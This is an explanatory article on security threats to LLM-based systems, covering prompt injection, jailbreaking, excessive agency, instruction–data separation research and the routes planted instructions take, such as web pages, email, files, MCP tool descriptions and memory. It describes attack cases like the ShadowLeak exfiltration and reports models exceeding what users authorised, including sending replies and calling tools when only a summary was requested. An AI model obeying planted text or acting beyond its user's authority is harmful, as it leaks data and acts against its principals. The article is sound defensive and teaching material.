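# Security threats to systems built on language models: prompt injection, excessive agency and why content moderation does not stop them

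## How a system built on a language model works, and what security asks of it

The security of systems built on language models is a young branch of computer security. In these systems, a large language model (LLM), a program that continues a piece of text, works together with prompts, data sources, tools and ordinary code. An LLM-based system may answer questions from a company's files, write and run software, or handle someone's correspondence. It takes instructions in ordinary language, but it also reads a lot of text from people who aren't authorized to instruct it, and a sentence in a web page or an email can change what it does. This is usually called prompt injection. How much harm follows depends on what the system is able to do, and a system that can do more than its task requires has excessive agency. Exact definitions of both terms depend on the parts of the system, so this section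 describes the parts first.

### Tokens, context and roles

Software first turns text into tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the language model's fixed vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word. Given the tokens x₁, …, xₙ, the model computes a probability for every vocabulary entry as the next token, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. It repeats these steps to produce a full reply, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

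A model trained only to predict text may be as likely to continue a question with more questions as with an answer. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good replies and then on people's comparisons between replies. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes this sequence in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. After this training, the model tends to follow instructions, though it still works by predicting tokens.

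All the text the model receives for one output is its context. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, shows how one working product puts this text together. The product is Codex CLI, a programming assistant from OpenAI that runs on the user's own computer. The ordinary code around its model, the harness, supplies the context as a list of items, and each item in the initial list carries a role label. In decreasing order of priority the labels are system, developer, user and assistant, the last of which marks the model's own earlier replies. Standing instructions that tell the model what the application is for make up the system prompt, which comes before the user's message. (Names vary a little. In OpenAI's interface the company's server writes the system message and the application's builder writes other instructions; NIST's definition of a system prompt covers both.)

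Developers train models to give these labels different weight. Accordingly, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, separates root-level rules from defaults that developers or users can override. But a label records where the harness placed a text, not who wrote it. For example, the Codex harness, as Bolin describes it, puts a description of the current folder and command shell under the user label, although the user didn't type it, and can add instructions gathered from several sources under the same label. A harness may or may not keep a separate record of who wrote a text, which is its provenance.

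In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds passages relevant to the user's question in a collection of documents, and the harness adds them to the context. This lets a company change the information its system uses without retraining the model. It also lets anyone who can edit a document in the collection write part of the context.

### Tool calls and the agent loop

The system described so far only produces text. To let it act, the developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the parameters it accepts. The model can then produce a tool call, a structured output that names a tool and fills in its parameters. The tool call is also just text and has no effect until the harness executes it.

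An agent is an LLM-based system in which the model chooses actions over several steps by calling tools. It runs in a loop. The model reads the context and chooses an action, the harness executes the action, and the model reads the result. Suppose, for example, that an agent works as a mail assistant for an employee of a small firm and has tools to read the employee's inbox, search the firm's shared files and send messages. The employee asks for a summary of today's mail. In one of today's messages, a stranger asks for a certain contract from the shared files to be forwarded to an outside address. The message is short and polite, and it looks like an ordinary business letter. The loop then runs as follows.

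1. The harness assembles the context from the system prompt, the definitions of the tools and the employee's request.
2. The model produces a tool call that asks for today's messages.
3. The harness fetches them with the employee's mail credentials and appends their text to the context, the stranger's message included.
4. The model runs again on the longer context. It may now write the summary, which ends the turn and returns control to the employee. It may also produce another tool call, for instance a search for the contract.
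5. In the latter case the harness runs the search, appends the contract and runs the model once more, and the next tool call may send the contract out.

In a correct run, the summary mentions that a stranger has asked for the contract, and the employee decides how to respond. In a bad run, the system sends the contract outside the firm. The calls in the bad run are well formed, and the employee's account is authorized to make them. A call to send a contract has the same tool name and fields whether the employee or the stranger asked for it.

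Some features of the loop make such cases harder to follow in practice. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. Codex also sends the whole history with each request, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and a message that enters at the third step is still there at the thirtieth. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for input and output together, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when the count passes a threshold. In an early version of Codex, the model itself summarized the history, and such a summary can keep the substance of a stranger's request but lose the information that it came from a stranger.

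Other systems keep material for longer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists long-term memory as one of an agent's core parts, along with the model, the planning component and the tools. If the mail assistant stored notes about correspondents, text from today's mail could enter the context of a task next month.

### What there is to protect

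Computer security traditionally sorts harms under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those with a right to it. The firm loses confidentiality when the assistant forwards the contract. Even with no outsider involved, it would also lose some if the assistant searched the shared files through an account with unrestricted access and told the employee what is in the personnel folder.

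Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as the people entitled to decide about them intend. NIST describes an integrity violation in an AI system as an attacker forcing the system to work against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker. If the assistant leaves an urgent complaint out of a summary because another message contained an instruction to omit it, that violates integrity even though no secret has leaked. Availability means timely and reliable access. The employee loses it if a message sends the assistant into a long series of pointless searches and the summary never arrives.

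One event can fall under several of these headings. Forwarding the contract breaks confidentiality, and it also breaks integrity, because the assistant has done something its user did not ask for. Chu classes integrity as the dominant concern in every part of an agent system, because the harm comes from actions contrary to what the user intended. This is one author's classification and not a measurement, but it suits the mail example well, since the contract leaks because the employee's own assistant sends it out, not because somebody broke into a database and read it.

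### Who may direct the system, and how far

A principal is a person or organisation on whose authority the system may act. The employee, the firm that operates the assistant and the developer who built it are all principals. Their authority has limits. For example, the employee can have the assistant read the employee's own mail, but cannot give it access to the personnel folder, because the employee does not have that access.

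Chu defines a principal hierarchy for resolving conflicts between principals' instructions. It is a strict ordering p₁ ≻ p₂ ≻ … ≻ pₙ in which an earlier principal's instructions take precedence over a later one's. The typical order is developer, operator, user, environment. The environment, which Chu calls the least trusted principal, is everything the agent encounters while it works, such as web pages, files and incoming mail.

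That last step is questionable. A ranking settles conflicts, and the mail example has no open conflict, because the employee never said anything about the contract. If the stranger held even the lowest rank, the request could stand simply because nobody of higher rank had contradicted it. It is clearer to say that the stranger is not a principal at all and that the message is untrusted content, meaning text in the context written by someone with no authority to direct the system. The label depends on the author's authority, not honesty, so a truthful colleague's message is also untrusted content for the employee's assistant, which should report what the colleague wants and not simply carry it out. The assistant still cannot discard such text, since its task is to summarise it.

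A trust boundary is a place where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The stranger's message crosses one when the harness puts it into the context. According to Chu, systems typically return tool results to the context without explicitly marking how far to trust them, so the context may hold no record of the crossing. Another boundary lies where the harness receives a tool call from the model and carries it out, and a third lies where an outgoing message leaves the firm.

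A privilege is a right to do something in a system, such as open a mailbox or send from a given address. Each tool gives the system the privileges of the account behind it. The principle of least privilege limits these rights to the minimum that the assigned task requires. NIST's glossary entry *least privilege* applies it both to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", which fits the mail assistant. To summarize today's mail, the assistant needs only the right to read that mail. It would also need the rights to search shared files and send messages if the same employee might ask it tomorrow to find a price list and mail it to a client. Least privilege is therefore harder to define for an assistant whose tasks change every hour than for a program with one fixed task, because no single set of rights is the minimum for every task.

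### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Providers of language models put much work into content moderation, which checks whether a text is acceptable, for example whether it is hateful or encourages self-harm. Security concerns whether an action is permitted, on whose authority and with which data. Both can lead the system to refuse something, and product descriptions often call both "safety". But whether a text is acceptable and whether an action is permitted are different questions, and in the mail example they have different answers.

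The stranger's message is polite, and a model that sorts texts into forbidden categories would have no reason to flag it, but the assistant is not permitted to forward the contract because of it. Suppose another of today's messages is a stream of abuse from an angry customer. The text is plainly unacceptable, yet the assistant may still read and summarise it, because it is part of the employee's mail and the employee asked. If the employee types a request to forward the contract to a given address, the assistant may have good authority to act, but it has none if the same request arrives by mail from a stranger. Because the words are identical, inspecting them alone cannot settle whether the assistant may act.

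NIST makes a similar distinction in its classification of attackers' goals. Alongside breaches of availability, integrity and privacy, it lists misuse enablement, in which an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on how a system may be used, such as those meant to prevent harmful output. Moderation mainly addresses this last goal. The distinction applies to goals rather than techniques, since NIST also points out that the same technique can serve several goals. A single message can concern both security and moderation, as when someone tries to make the assistant send threats from the employee's address.

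The names of the main threats follow from these distinctions. In direct prompt injection, a user's own input makes the system depart from what its developer intended, for example when the employee gets the mail assistant to disclose a confidential system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, instructions in content that the system reads make it act against its user or operator, as the stranger's message attempts to do. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its maker has forbidden. Jailbreaks and direct injections overlap, and NIST treats both as attacks by the system's primary user, but "jailbreak" refers to the forbidden output and "injection" to input instructions that have no authority.

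Excessive agency means that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires. The term comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses. OWASP (2026) released the latest edition of its list for language-model applications in August 2026. In the preceding edition, OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a weakness that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause. Even without an attacker, if the mail assistant misread the employee's request and sent the contract to the wrong client, its unneeded permission to send messages would allow the same damage as in the stranger's case. OWASP gives a similar example, in which an assistant is meant to summarise incoming mail but the developer has chosen a mail plugin that can also send messages.

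## Why text that a model reads can act as an instruction

The stranger's email can lead the mail assistant to forward the contract because the model receives the email and the employee's request through the same input and processes them in the same way. A model can make this mistake even when the sender means no harm. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, set up Phi-3, a Microsoft model, as an email client, told it never to act on requests found in emails and asked it for a summary. One email, from a colleague planning a team event, asked the reader to confirm receipt, and the model produced a tool call to send the confirmation.

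### One sequence and one computation

The harness may keep the system prompt, the user's message and the fetched mail in separate fields, but software joins them before the model runs. It follows a chat template, which puts markers with role names around each part, and converts the result into a single sequence of tokens. In the template for Llama 3, an open model from Meta, a few special tokens mark the start of the system prompt, a few more mark the start of the user's message, and the rest is ordinary text (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, *Instructional Segment Embedding*, 2025). *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) points out that outside text can imitate these markers because they are themselves tokens. A well-designed harness can remove imitations, but the genuine markers are still just part of the model's input.

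The model then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each vocabulary entry. The word "send" gets the same vector in the employee's request and in the stranger's mail. Next come the attention layers, in which each token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens. A score determines how much it takes from each. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, give the standard score between token i and an earlier token j as

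aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The model computes the vectors qᵢ and kⱼ from its current representations of tokens i and j, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The formula has no term for who wrote token j. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token, which may begin a tool call.

The source of a text can still affect how a model treats it. After the first layer, a token's representation includes information from the tokens before it, including role markers, and a model can learn in training to give more weight to text that follows a user marker. But no step in the computation enforces this learned tendency. If a stranger's wording makes a tool call the most likely continuation, the model will probably produce one. Developers also train chat models to respond to instructions anywhere in their input, which makes the models easy to use but works against any boundary based on source.

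### What a database guarantees

Programmers met a similar problem decades ago in SQL, the language of database queries. Suppose a recruiter's website lets staff search for a candidate by name, and the program builds its query by joining strings:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM candidates WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

This works for Susan. For O'Brien, the database receives `WHERE name = 'O'Brien'`, takes the apostrophe inside the name for the end of the name, and tries to read the remaining letters as part of the command. Here the result is only an error message. But someone who typed valid SQL after the apostrophe could change what the query does, for example so that it returns every record. This is SQL injection. The remedy is a parameterised query:

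```
query = "SELECT * FROM candidates WHERE name = ?"
execute(query, [name])
```

The database now analyses the command while the question mark is still an empty placeholder, which fixes what the command does. It then inserts the name as a value to compare with stored names, so it never treats anything a user types as part of the command. The programmer doesn't have to recognise or anticipate hostile input, but only programs that use this method are protected.

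A parameterised database query fixes the instruction before the data arrives, but a language model has no such stage. Even when an interface has separate fields for system and user messages, the chat template joins them again. A candidate's name also never needs to affect the structure of a database query, whereas a model's summary of an email has to depend on every sentence in it.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against equating prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of 8 December 2025. In his example, a recruitment system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. The model may act on it. David C argues that this can't be repaired the way SQL injection can, because inside the model "there is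 only ever 'next token'". Training a model to put instructions first, marking data as data and detecting injections all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and prefers to regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that others can trick into misusing its privileges. Developers can still reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, but a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of a language model.

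### Role labels and writing style

David C reasons from how the models work, but it takes experiments to find out whether role labels nevertheless work inside a trained model. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors. In ordinary conversations, text under the user label also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them might learn the style instead of the label. To avoid this, the researchers made five copies of each passage of non-conversational web text and wrapped each copy in the markers of a different role: system, user, the model's reasoning, its reply or tool output. The copies had the same words, so the probe could learn only the traces that the markers leave. For a token t with internal vector hₜ, the probe gives a probability for each role, and the researchers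 call P(user | hₜ) the token's "Userness".

To test label against style, the next experiment took text that users had written in 200 sampled real conversations and put it under the tool label, as if it came from a web page. If the label determined which role the models perceived, Userness should have fallen to about zero. In four open models it stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. In another test, on a conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct label, 83% with no labels and 85% under the user label. Text also registered less as system text the later it appeared in the sequence, and adding system markers made no difference.

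In 1,000 attempts to redirect an agent through a web page, the success rate rose with the injected command's Userness score, from 2% at the lowest scores to 70% at the highest. Ye and colleagues conclude that injected commands work because they sound like a user.

The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the finding may not carry over to the largest systems. A probe also reads only certain directions in a model's internal space, and the true label may be preserved in others. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers directly to tell instruction tokens from data tokens in an ordinary Llama 3.1 model, and the classifiers did so reliably after several layers. The label may therefore still be present in the model but have less influence than style.

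### Measuring separation

Probes require access to a model's internal vectors. Zverev and colleagues had earlier proposed a measure that starts from behaviour. They treat a model g as a function of two inputs, instructions and data, that returns a probability distribution over replies. Let s be a task, d some data and x an extra instruction that has nothing to do with the task. The separation score is

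sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here + joins two texts, D measures how much two distributions differ, and E is the average over many combinations of s, d and x. The formula compares the model's replies when x is in the data with those when x is in the instructions. If a model simply joins its two inputs into one string, where x appears makes no difference and the score is 0. A high score means that x has very different effects in the two places.

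Nobody can compute this exactly, because there are far too many possible replies. The practical version uses a witness w, a word that almost certainly appears in the reply if the model carries out x and almost never appears otherwise. In one example the task is to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a failed product launch, and x asks what a group of crows is called. The witness is "murder". If yᵢᴵ is the reply to item i with x among the instructions and yᵢᴰ the reply with x in the data, the empirical score is

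ŝep(g) = #{i : wᵢ ∈ yᵢᴵ and wᵢ ∉ yᵢᴰ} / #{i : wᵢ ∈ yᵢᴵ}

where # counts items. In words, it is the share of the extra instructions the model can carry out that it leaves alone when they appear in the data. A companion score for utility is the share of all items in which the witness appears when x is an instruction, since a model that never answers such questions is not much use.

On a dataset of 9,160 items, nine models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13.3% and 73.2% without special measures. More capable models did no better. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, while the older GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%, perhaps because a stronger model can both do the task and answer the stray question. Further training for this purpose (fine-tuning) raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5% but lowered their average utility from 67.8% to 50.0%. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score to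 95.3% with no loss of utility, though GPT-4 had also helped to generate the dataset.

These figures are now out of date, and even at the time they probably made the models look worse than they were. The test put instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message, and models are trained to answer questions in a user's message. However, the score is an average over harmless questions, and an attacker can look for the cases that fail. At 95.3%, GPT-4 still answered the stray question in roughly 400 items.

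### Building the source into the model

Zverev and colleagues suspected that solving the problem would require changing the model's architecture. Several groups have since tried to label the model's input by source in a way that outside text cannot imitate. The harness supplies the label separately from the text, and the model uses it in its computation.

Wu and colleagues add a learned vector to each token's embedding, with a different vector for system, user, data and model output text. This raised average resistance to attacks by up to 15.75 percentage points on one benchmark and 18.68 on another. ASIDE, a method from Zverev and colleagues, instead applies a fixed 90-degree rotation to the embedding of every data token, so a word has a different vector in data than in an instruction. The rotation adds no parameters. The researchers trained the altered models on ordinary instruction data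 with no examples of attacks. The models' scores for separating instructions from data were 12.3 to 44.1 points higher than those of standard versions of the same models. On one set of indirect injections, the average share of attacks that succeeded fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, but on a harder set it fell only from 45% to 36%. To test whether the rotation caused the improvement, the researchers gave the injected text the embeddings of instructions and changed nothing else. The model then followed the injected text almost twice as often.

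A signal added only at the input can fade in later layers. In the same study, classifiers could tell instructions from data perfectly at the first layer of models with Wu and colleagues' added vectors, but at later layers they did hardly better than in ordinary models. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) proposes adding the signal again at every layer.

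Other designs change attention itself. Zhang and colleagues add a term to the attention score, which becomes aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ), where rᵢ and rⱼ are the source labels of the two tokens. Training starts with strongly negative values of B wherever the assistant's or user's tokens attend to untrusted ones. They report attack success near zero on four datasets and general usefulness similar to the original model's. But in their attack-training examples, only the injected sentence is labelled untrusted, while the document around it counts as permitted content. In real use, the injected sentence in an email isn't identified in advance, so the harness would have to label the whole email as untrusted. The negative term would then suppress attention to the text that the user wants summarised. The usefulness test, which consists of 805 general instructions, does not show how much this would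 impair such tasks.

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a usable boundary between trusted and untrusted text. In most of their tests of agents, the researchers label all tool results as untrusted. Each attention layer in a model has many heads that compute attention separately. The researchers give every head a set of learned gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply its attention to each kind of text before the weights are normalised. A head that helps the model follow instructions can thus learn to ignore untrusted text while another head still reads it. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the method trains only 46,080 numbers.

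On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks for agents, the gates cut the attack success rate against this model from 23.1% to 0.9%, and the model completed slightly more tasks than before. The strongest automated attack the researchers trained succeeded 99% of the time against the unprotected model and 1% of the time against the gated one. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI had already trained to rank its sources, the rates were 97% without the gates and 10% with them. The role probes of Ye and colleagues also identified tool output in that model much more accurately once it had the gates.

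The gates also reduced the share of tasks the Llama model completed on another agent benchmark, from 33.7% to 18.3%. When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B to report suspicious instructions in emails, it flagged 3% of them with the gates and 11% without. Attackers with full access to the gated model's weights still succeeded, though they needed about three times as much computation. ASIDE did much worse in this comparison. Models with rotated embeddings largely lost the ability to call tools and completed at most 10% of agent tasks. ASIDE's own tests had covered only single exchanges, so they could not have detected this.

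### How far the problem is inherent

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that the problem is inherent in ordinary models. They require that a model's decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or call a tool, stay the same when outside text changes only in form, for example through translation or different encoding.

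1. Outside text must influence the computation behind these decisions, or the model could not use it at all.
2. The model cannot perfectly recover the source of a text from its internal vectors. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce the same distribution of vectors and 1 if the distributions do not overlap.
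3. Training covers a finite number of wordings, and an attacker has an unlimited supply.

Therefore, no mechanism inside the shared computation can guarantee the property. This result is weaker than it sounds. The overlap in the second step is certain for the first embeddings, since instructions and data use many of the same words, but it is only assumed for the deeper layers. The lack of a guarantee also does not mean that a model will fail, and in the paper's own small test two models refused every injected request. The property also does not cover authority, since a model that obeyed strangers regardless of how they worded their requests would satisfy it.

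The theorem exempts models with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, models with hard limits on attention, and systems in which a program outside the model authorizes actions. The authors also count ASIDE as an early case of the separation they call for, which seems too generous. A stranger cannot forge ASIDE's label, but the model still has to learn how to respond to it, and some attacks still succeed. A guarantee like the database's would require the mail to have no influence on the choice of action. Attention limits strict enough to ensure this within a single model would also stop it from using the mail. David C's doubt about full mitigation therefore still applies to a single model that both reads outside text and chooses actions. Even so, results with attention gates show that the rate of successful attacks can be greatly reduced.

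Even perfect separation of instructions from data would leave a problem that the comparison with SQL leaves out. Shilov and colleagues note that some tasks properly require a system to follow outside instructions, such as those for installing a software package. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The statement is information, not a command, and the agent should act on it if it is true. They argue informally that no fixed policy can get this right, because an agent that accepts such statements will accept false ones, while ignoring them will block legitimate refunds.

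They also tested whether models keep to what the user has authorized. The user asked only for a summary, and an email said that an automated reply would be fine. Llama 3.3 sent a reply in 49.8% of cases, and a version with extra training to ignore injected instructions did so in 85.1%. Shilov and colleagues also found that the same trained version called tools in about 30% of cases where the user had asked only for a summary. This is one model and one training method, but it shows that a model trained to resist injected commands can still go beyond what the user asked for. In the refund case, the agent would also need evidence from somewhere other than the email, such as the department's own records.

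## Direct and indirect prompt injection

Programmers found in 2022 that language models could confuse instructions with data, before anyone had tried to measure this. According to *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), Jon Cefalu reported the problem privately to OpenAI in May of that year, and it stayed confidential until Riley Goodside published examples on Twitter in September. In the fixed part of the prompt, Goodside asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model of the time, to translate the text below it into French. That text contained an instruction to write something else instead, and the model followed it, even when the fixed part warned that the text might contain tricks.

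A day later, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Developers were building applications by joining a fixed instruction to whatever the user typed, which reminded Willison of SQL injection. He hoped for an interface with separate inputs for instructions and data, but soon learned that one OpenAI model already had such an interface and was still vulnerable. Four days after the first post, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

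### What a user can gain

The first public target of prompt injection was a Twitter bot that a recruitment startup released on 15 September 2022. The bot used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work, and people quickly found that they could steer it. One user got it to reveal its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work, in the "we" form. Another got it to say that "we" would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

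Those instructions had little value, but other prompts may be worth stealing. Selvi points out that a prompt can include worked examples of the task, which may contain confidential information. A company may also regard the prompt as intellectual property, much like source code.

A user can gain more when the system has access to data or tools. Suppose a shop's support assistant looks up orders through an account that can read every customer's orders, and only a line in the system prompt tells the model to stick to the customer in the conversation. A customer who gets the model to disregard that line can see other people's addresses. A developer may also give the assistant a refund tool and tell the model to use it only with staff approval. If only that instruction prevents unapproved refunds, a customer may be able to talk the model into issuing one.

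Prompt injection is a security breach only when the user obtains information or causes an action without having the right to, or when the output affects somebody else. If someone tells a translation program to return a joke and it does, nobody is worse off. The Twitter bot's replies, however, appeared in public under the company's name. Selvi gives a less obvious example, in which a forum asks a model whether each new post is hate speech and the author of a hateful post gets the model to answer no. The word is harmless in itself, but it leads the forum to publish the post.

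The severity of a direct injection therefore depends mostly on what the surrounding software does with the model's answer. In the shop example, the harness could check the customer's identity itself and fetch only that customer's orders. The customer could still make the model say strange things, but would not get anyone else's address.

### How jailbreaking differs

Willison (2024) uses "prompt injection" only for attacks on applications that join a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted input, and "jailbreaking" for attempts to get around the safety filters built into the model itself. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes this distinction. Many people use "prompt injection" for any input that makes a model misbehave, which Willison objected to in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing".

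Not everyone uses the words this way. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) says he treated jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection until a conversation on X changed his mind. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, a vendor's guide, notes that OWASP's 2025 list groups the two together. The disagreement matters less if one asks whose rule an attack breaks and whom it harms. The table shows both for the mail assistant.

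| What the assistant does | Who wrote the text behind it | Whose rule this breaks | Whom it harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explains to the employee how to make a weapon | The employee | The model maker's | Possible victims of the weapon |
| Shows the employee a colleague's personnel file | The employee | The firm's | The colleague and the firm |
| Forwards the contract to a stranger | The stranger | The firm's and the employee's | The firm |
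| Sends threats from the employee's address | The stranger | The employee's and the model maker's | The recipient and the employee |

The first row is a jailbreak, the second a direct injection and the third an indirect one. In a jailbreak the user gets what they wanted, and the harm usually falls on other people. In an indirect injection the user is often the victim, and may only have asked for a summary. The last row is an indirect injection because the stranger has no authority over the assistant, and also a jailbreak because the model's maker forbids threats no matter who asks for them.

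Prompt injection and jailbreaking also overlap in technique. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) studied instructions that people had planted in web pages and found jailbreak-style wording in 43% of them, although few asked for forbidden content. The people who planted them apparently borrowed the wording to make a model drop its current task. In Selvi's forum example, by contrast, the injection gets forbidden content published, but the model doesn't have to write any of it.

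### The stages of an indirect injection

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone with no access to a system leaves instructions in outside text that the system is likely to retrieve. Early discussions of prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The researchers demonstrated indirect attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they built on GPT-4. They also noticed that an attacker might only need to give the model a goal, because the model could work out some of the steps itself.

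These demonstrations used systems from early 2023, so they show what was possible then, not how often the attacks worked. The list of possible harms is less dated and includes data theft, fraud, intrusion into other systems, the spread of malware, falsified summaries and denial of service. In the mail example, the stranger's request has to get through several stages before it can cause any of these harms.

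The first is placement. To place instructions in an employee's mail, an attacker needs only the employee's address. Planting them on a website is a little harder, because the attacker must run a site or find one that publishes contributions from outsiders. Site operators had planted 80.6% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in a general archive of the web. Another 17.6% were in material that sites hosted for others, such as job postings, and 1.8% were in comments and similar user posts.

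The next step is retrieval, when the harness puts the stranger's message into the context. The message has no effect until then, and the stranger does not control the timing. In the example, the employee asks for today's mail, so the message enters the context at once. If the assistant instead searched the mailbox for passages relevant to each question, the message could stay there for weeks before a question matched it.

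The software that fetches a document also determines which parts of it reach the model. Saxton (2026) tested this in *Hidden prompts in web content* with a fake council page about bin collections. The page contained six instructions for AI assistants, most of them invisible to an ordinary visitor, including instructions to run a command, email configuration files and tell the user that a £52 subscription was free. The text extractor dropped two of the six because they were in parts of the page it did not count as text. The other four reached the model looking just like the text about collection days, because the extractor kept the words but removed the styling that hid them from people.

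At the third stage the model treats the text as an instruction, for the reasons given in the previous section. This seems more likely when the page has been flattened into plain text. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages with planted instructions. The models complied most often, though still rarely, when they received plain text, which lacked the markup showing that the instructions were hidden. In six of the 5,200 runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and carried it out anyway.

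The model then calls its tools, first to search for the contract and then to send it in a message. Some injections need no tool call because the answer itself causes the harm. Greshake and colleagues describe search assistants that could hide a source or misstate what a document contains. They expected people to be deceived more easily when the facts are hard to check, for instance in a long document or a foreign language.

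The contract leaves the firm, and the employee may see no sign of it, because the assistant can send the contract and then write a good summary of the day's mail. A sent-mail folder might show the message, but not every system leaves such a trace. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a case called ShadowLeak, which involved the research agent in ChatGPT.

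According to that 2026 analysis, an email with visually hidden instructions could make the agent search the user's Gmail inbox for sensitive data and visit an outside web address that contained the data. The request came from the provider's servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser or the employer's network monitoring. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed by early August, with no public sign of victims.

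### Where planted instructions can enter

Web pages are the most open entry point, because anyone can publish one and a search may bring it up. Greshake and colleagues noted that attackers could use search-engine optimisation to push their pages towards the top of the results. They also found that Bing Chat, running in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, could pick up instructions on the current page that were invisible to the user. Some systems also give the model parts of a web page that visitors don't normally see, such as the headers a server sends with it or the metadata meant for search engines.

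With email, by contrast, the attacker chooses the recipient. Greshake and colleagues call this active delivery because the text arrives without the victim searching for anything. They also warn that an assistant that can read and send email could pass an instruction on to other people's assistants, which could then spread it further, like a computer worm.

Files often arrive through trusted channels. A colleague may upload a supplier's brochure to the shared folder, and if the harness records provenance at all, it will probably record the colleague rather than the supplier. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, mentions résumés with hidden requests to hire the candidate and academic papers with hidden requests for a good review. These attacks harm the employer or journal by causing a bad decision, without any data leaving the organisation.

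Code repositories are a special case because programmers routinely build on code written by strangers. In 2023 the concern was that text planted in imported code could influence a completion tool's suggestions, which would take effect only if a programmer accepted them. A coding agent such as Codex can read the same text and run commands itself. Lists of pre-approved commands are supposed to limit what an agent can do. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the vendor Pillar Security and a contributor to OWASP, said at a conference in June 2026 that these lists made some attacks easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already on them (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Fogel gave no figures, but the point is plausible, because pre-approval lets an agent run a command regardless of who asked for it.

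Attackers can also hide instructions in tool descriptions, a route that is easy to overlook. Unlike a stranger's email, these descriptions are meant to guide the model. When a firm connects its assistant to an outside provider's tools, that provider writes the descriptions. Chu warns of malicious servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Such a server looks to the agent like any other provider, but its tool descriptions contain hidden instructions that can cause data to leak. Google's definition of indirect injection includes this route. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) describes malicious instructions in "the data or tools" that a model uses and adds that an attack may not require any user input.

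Images can also carry instructions, since many models now read text in pictures. Greshake and colleagues built an early example of this kind of attack. The risk is greatest for agents that operate a browser using screenshots, and a filter that only inspects text will not detect instructions in an image.

The last two entry points, stored memory and messages from other agents, usually receive their text second-hand. An agent may read a planted instruction on a web page and save it, or something derived from it, as a note. Chu describes how this note could influence an unrelated session weeks later, without anything looking unusual when the agent saved it or when it used it. By then the note looks like the agent's own knowledge. Chu also cites a 2025 study, MINJA, in which people planted false entries in an agent's memory just by sending it queries.

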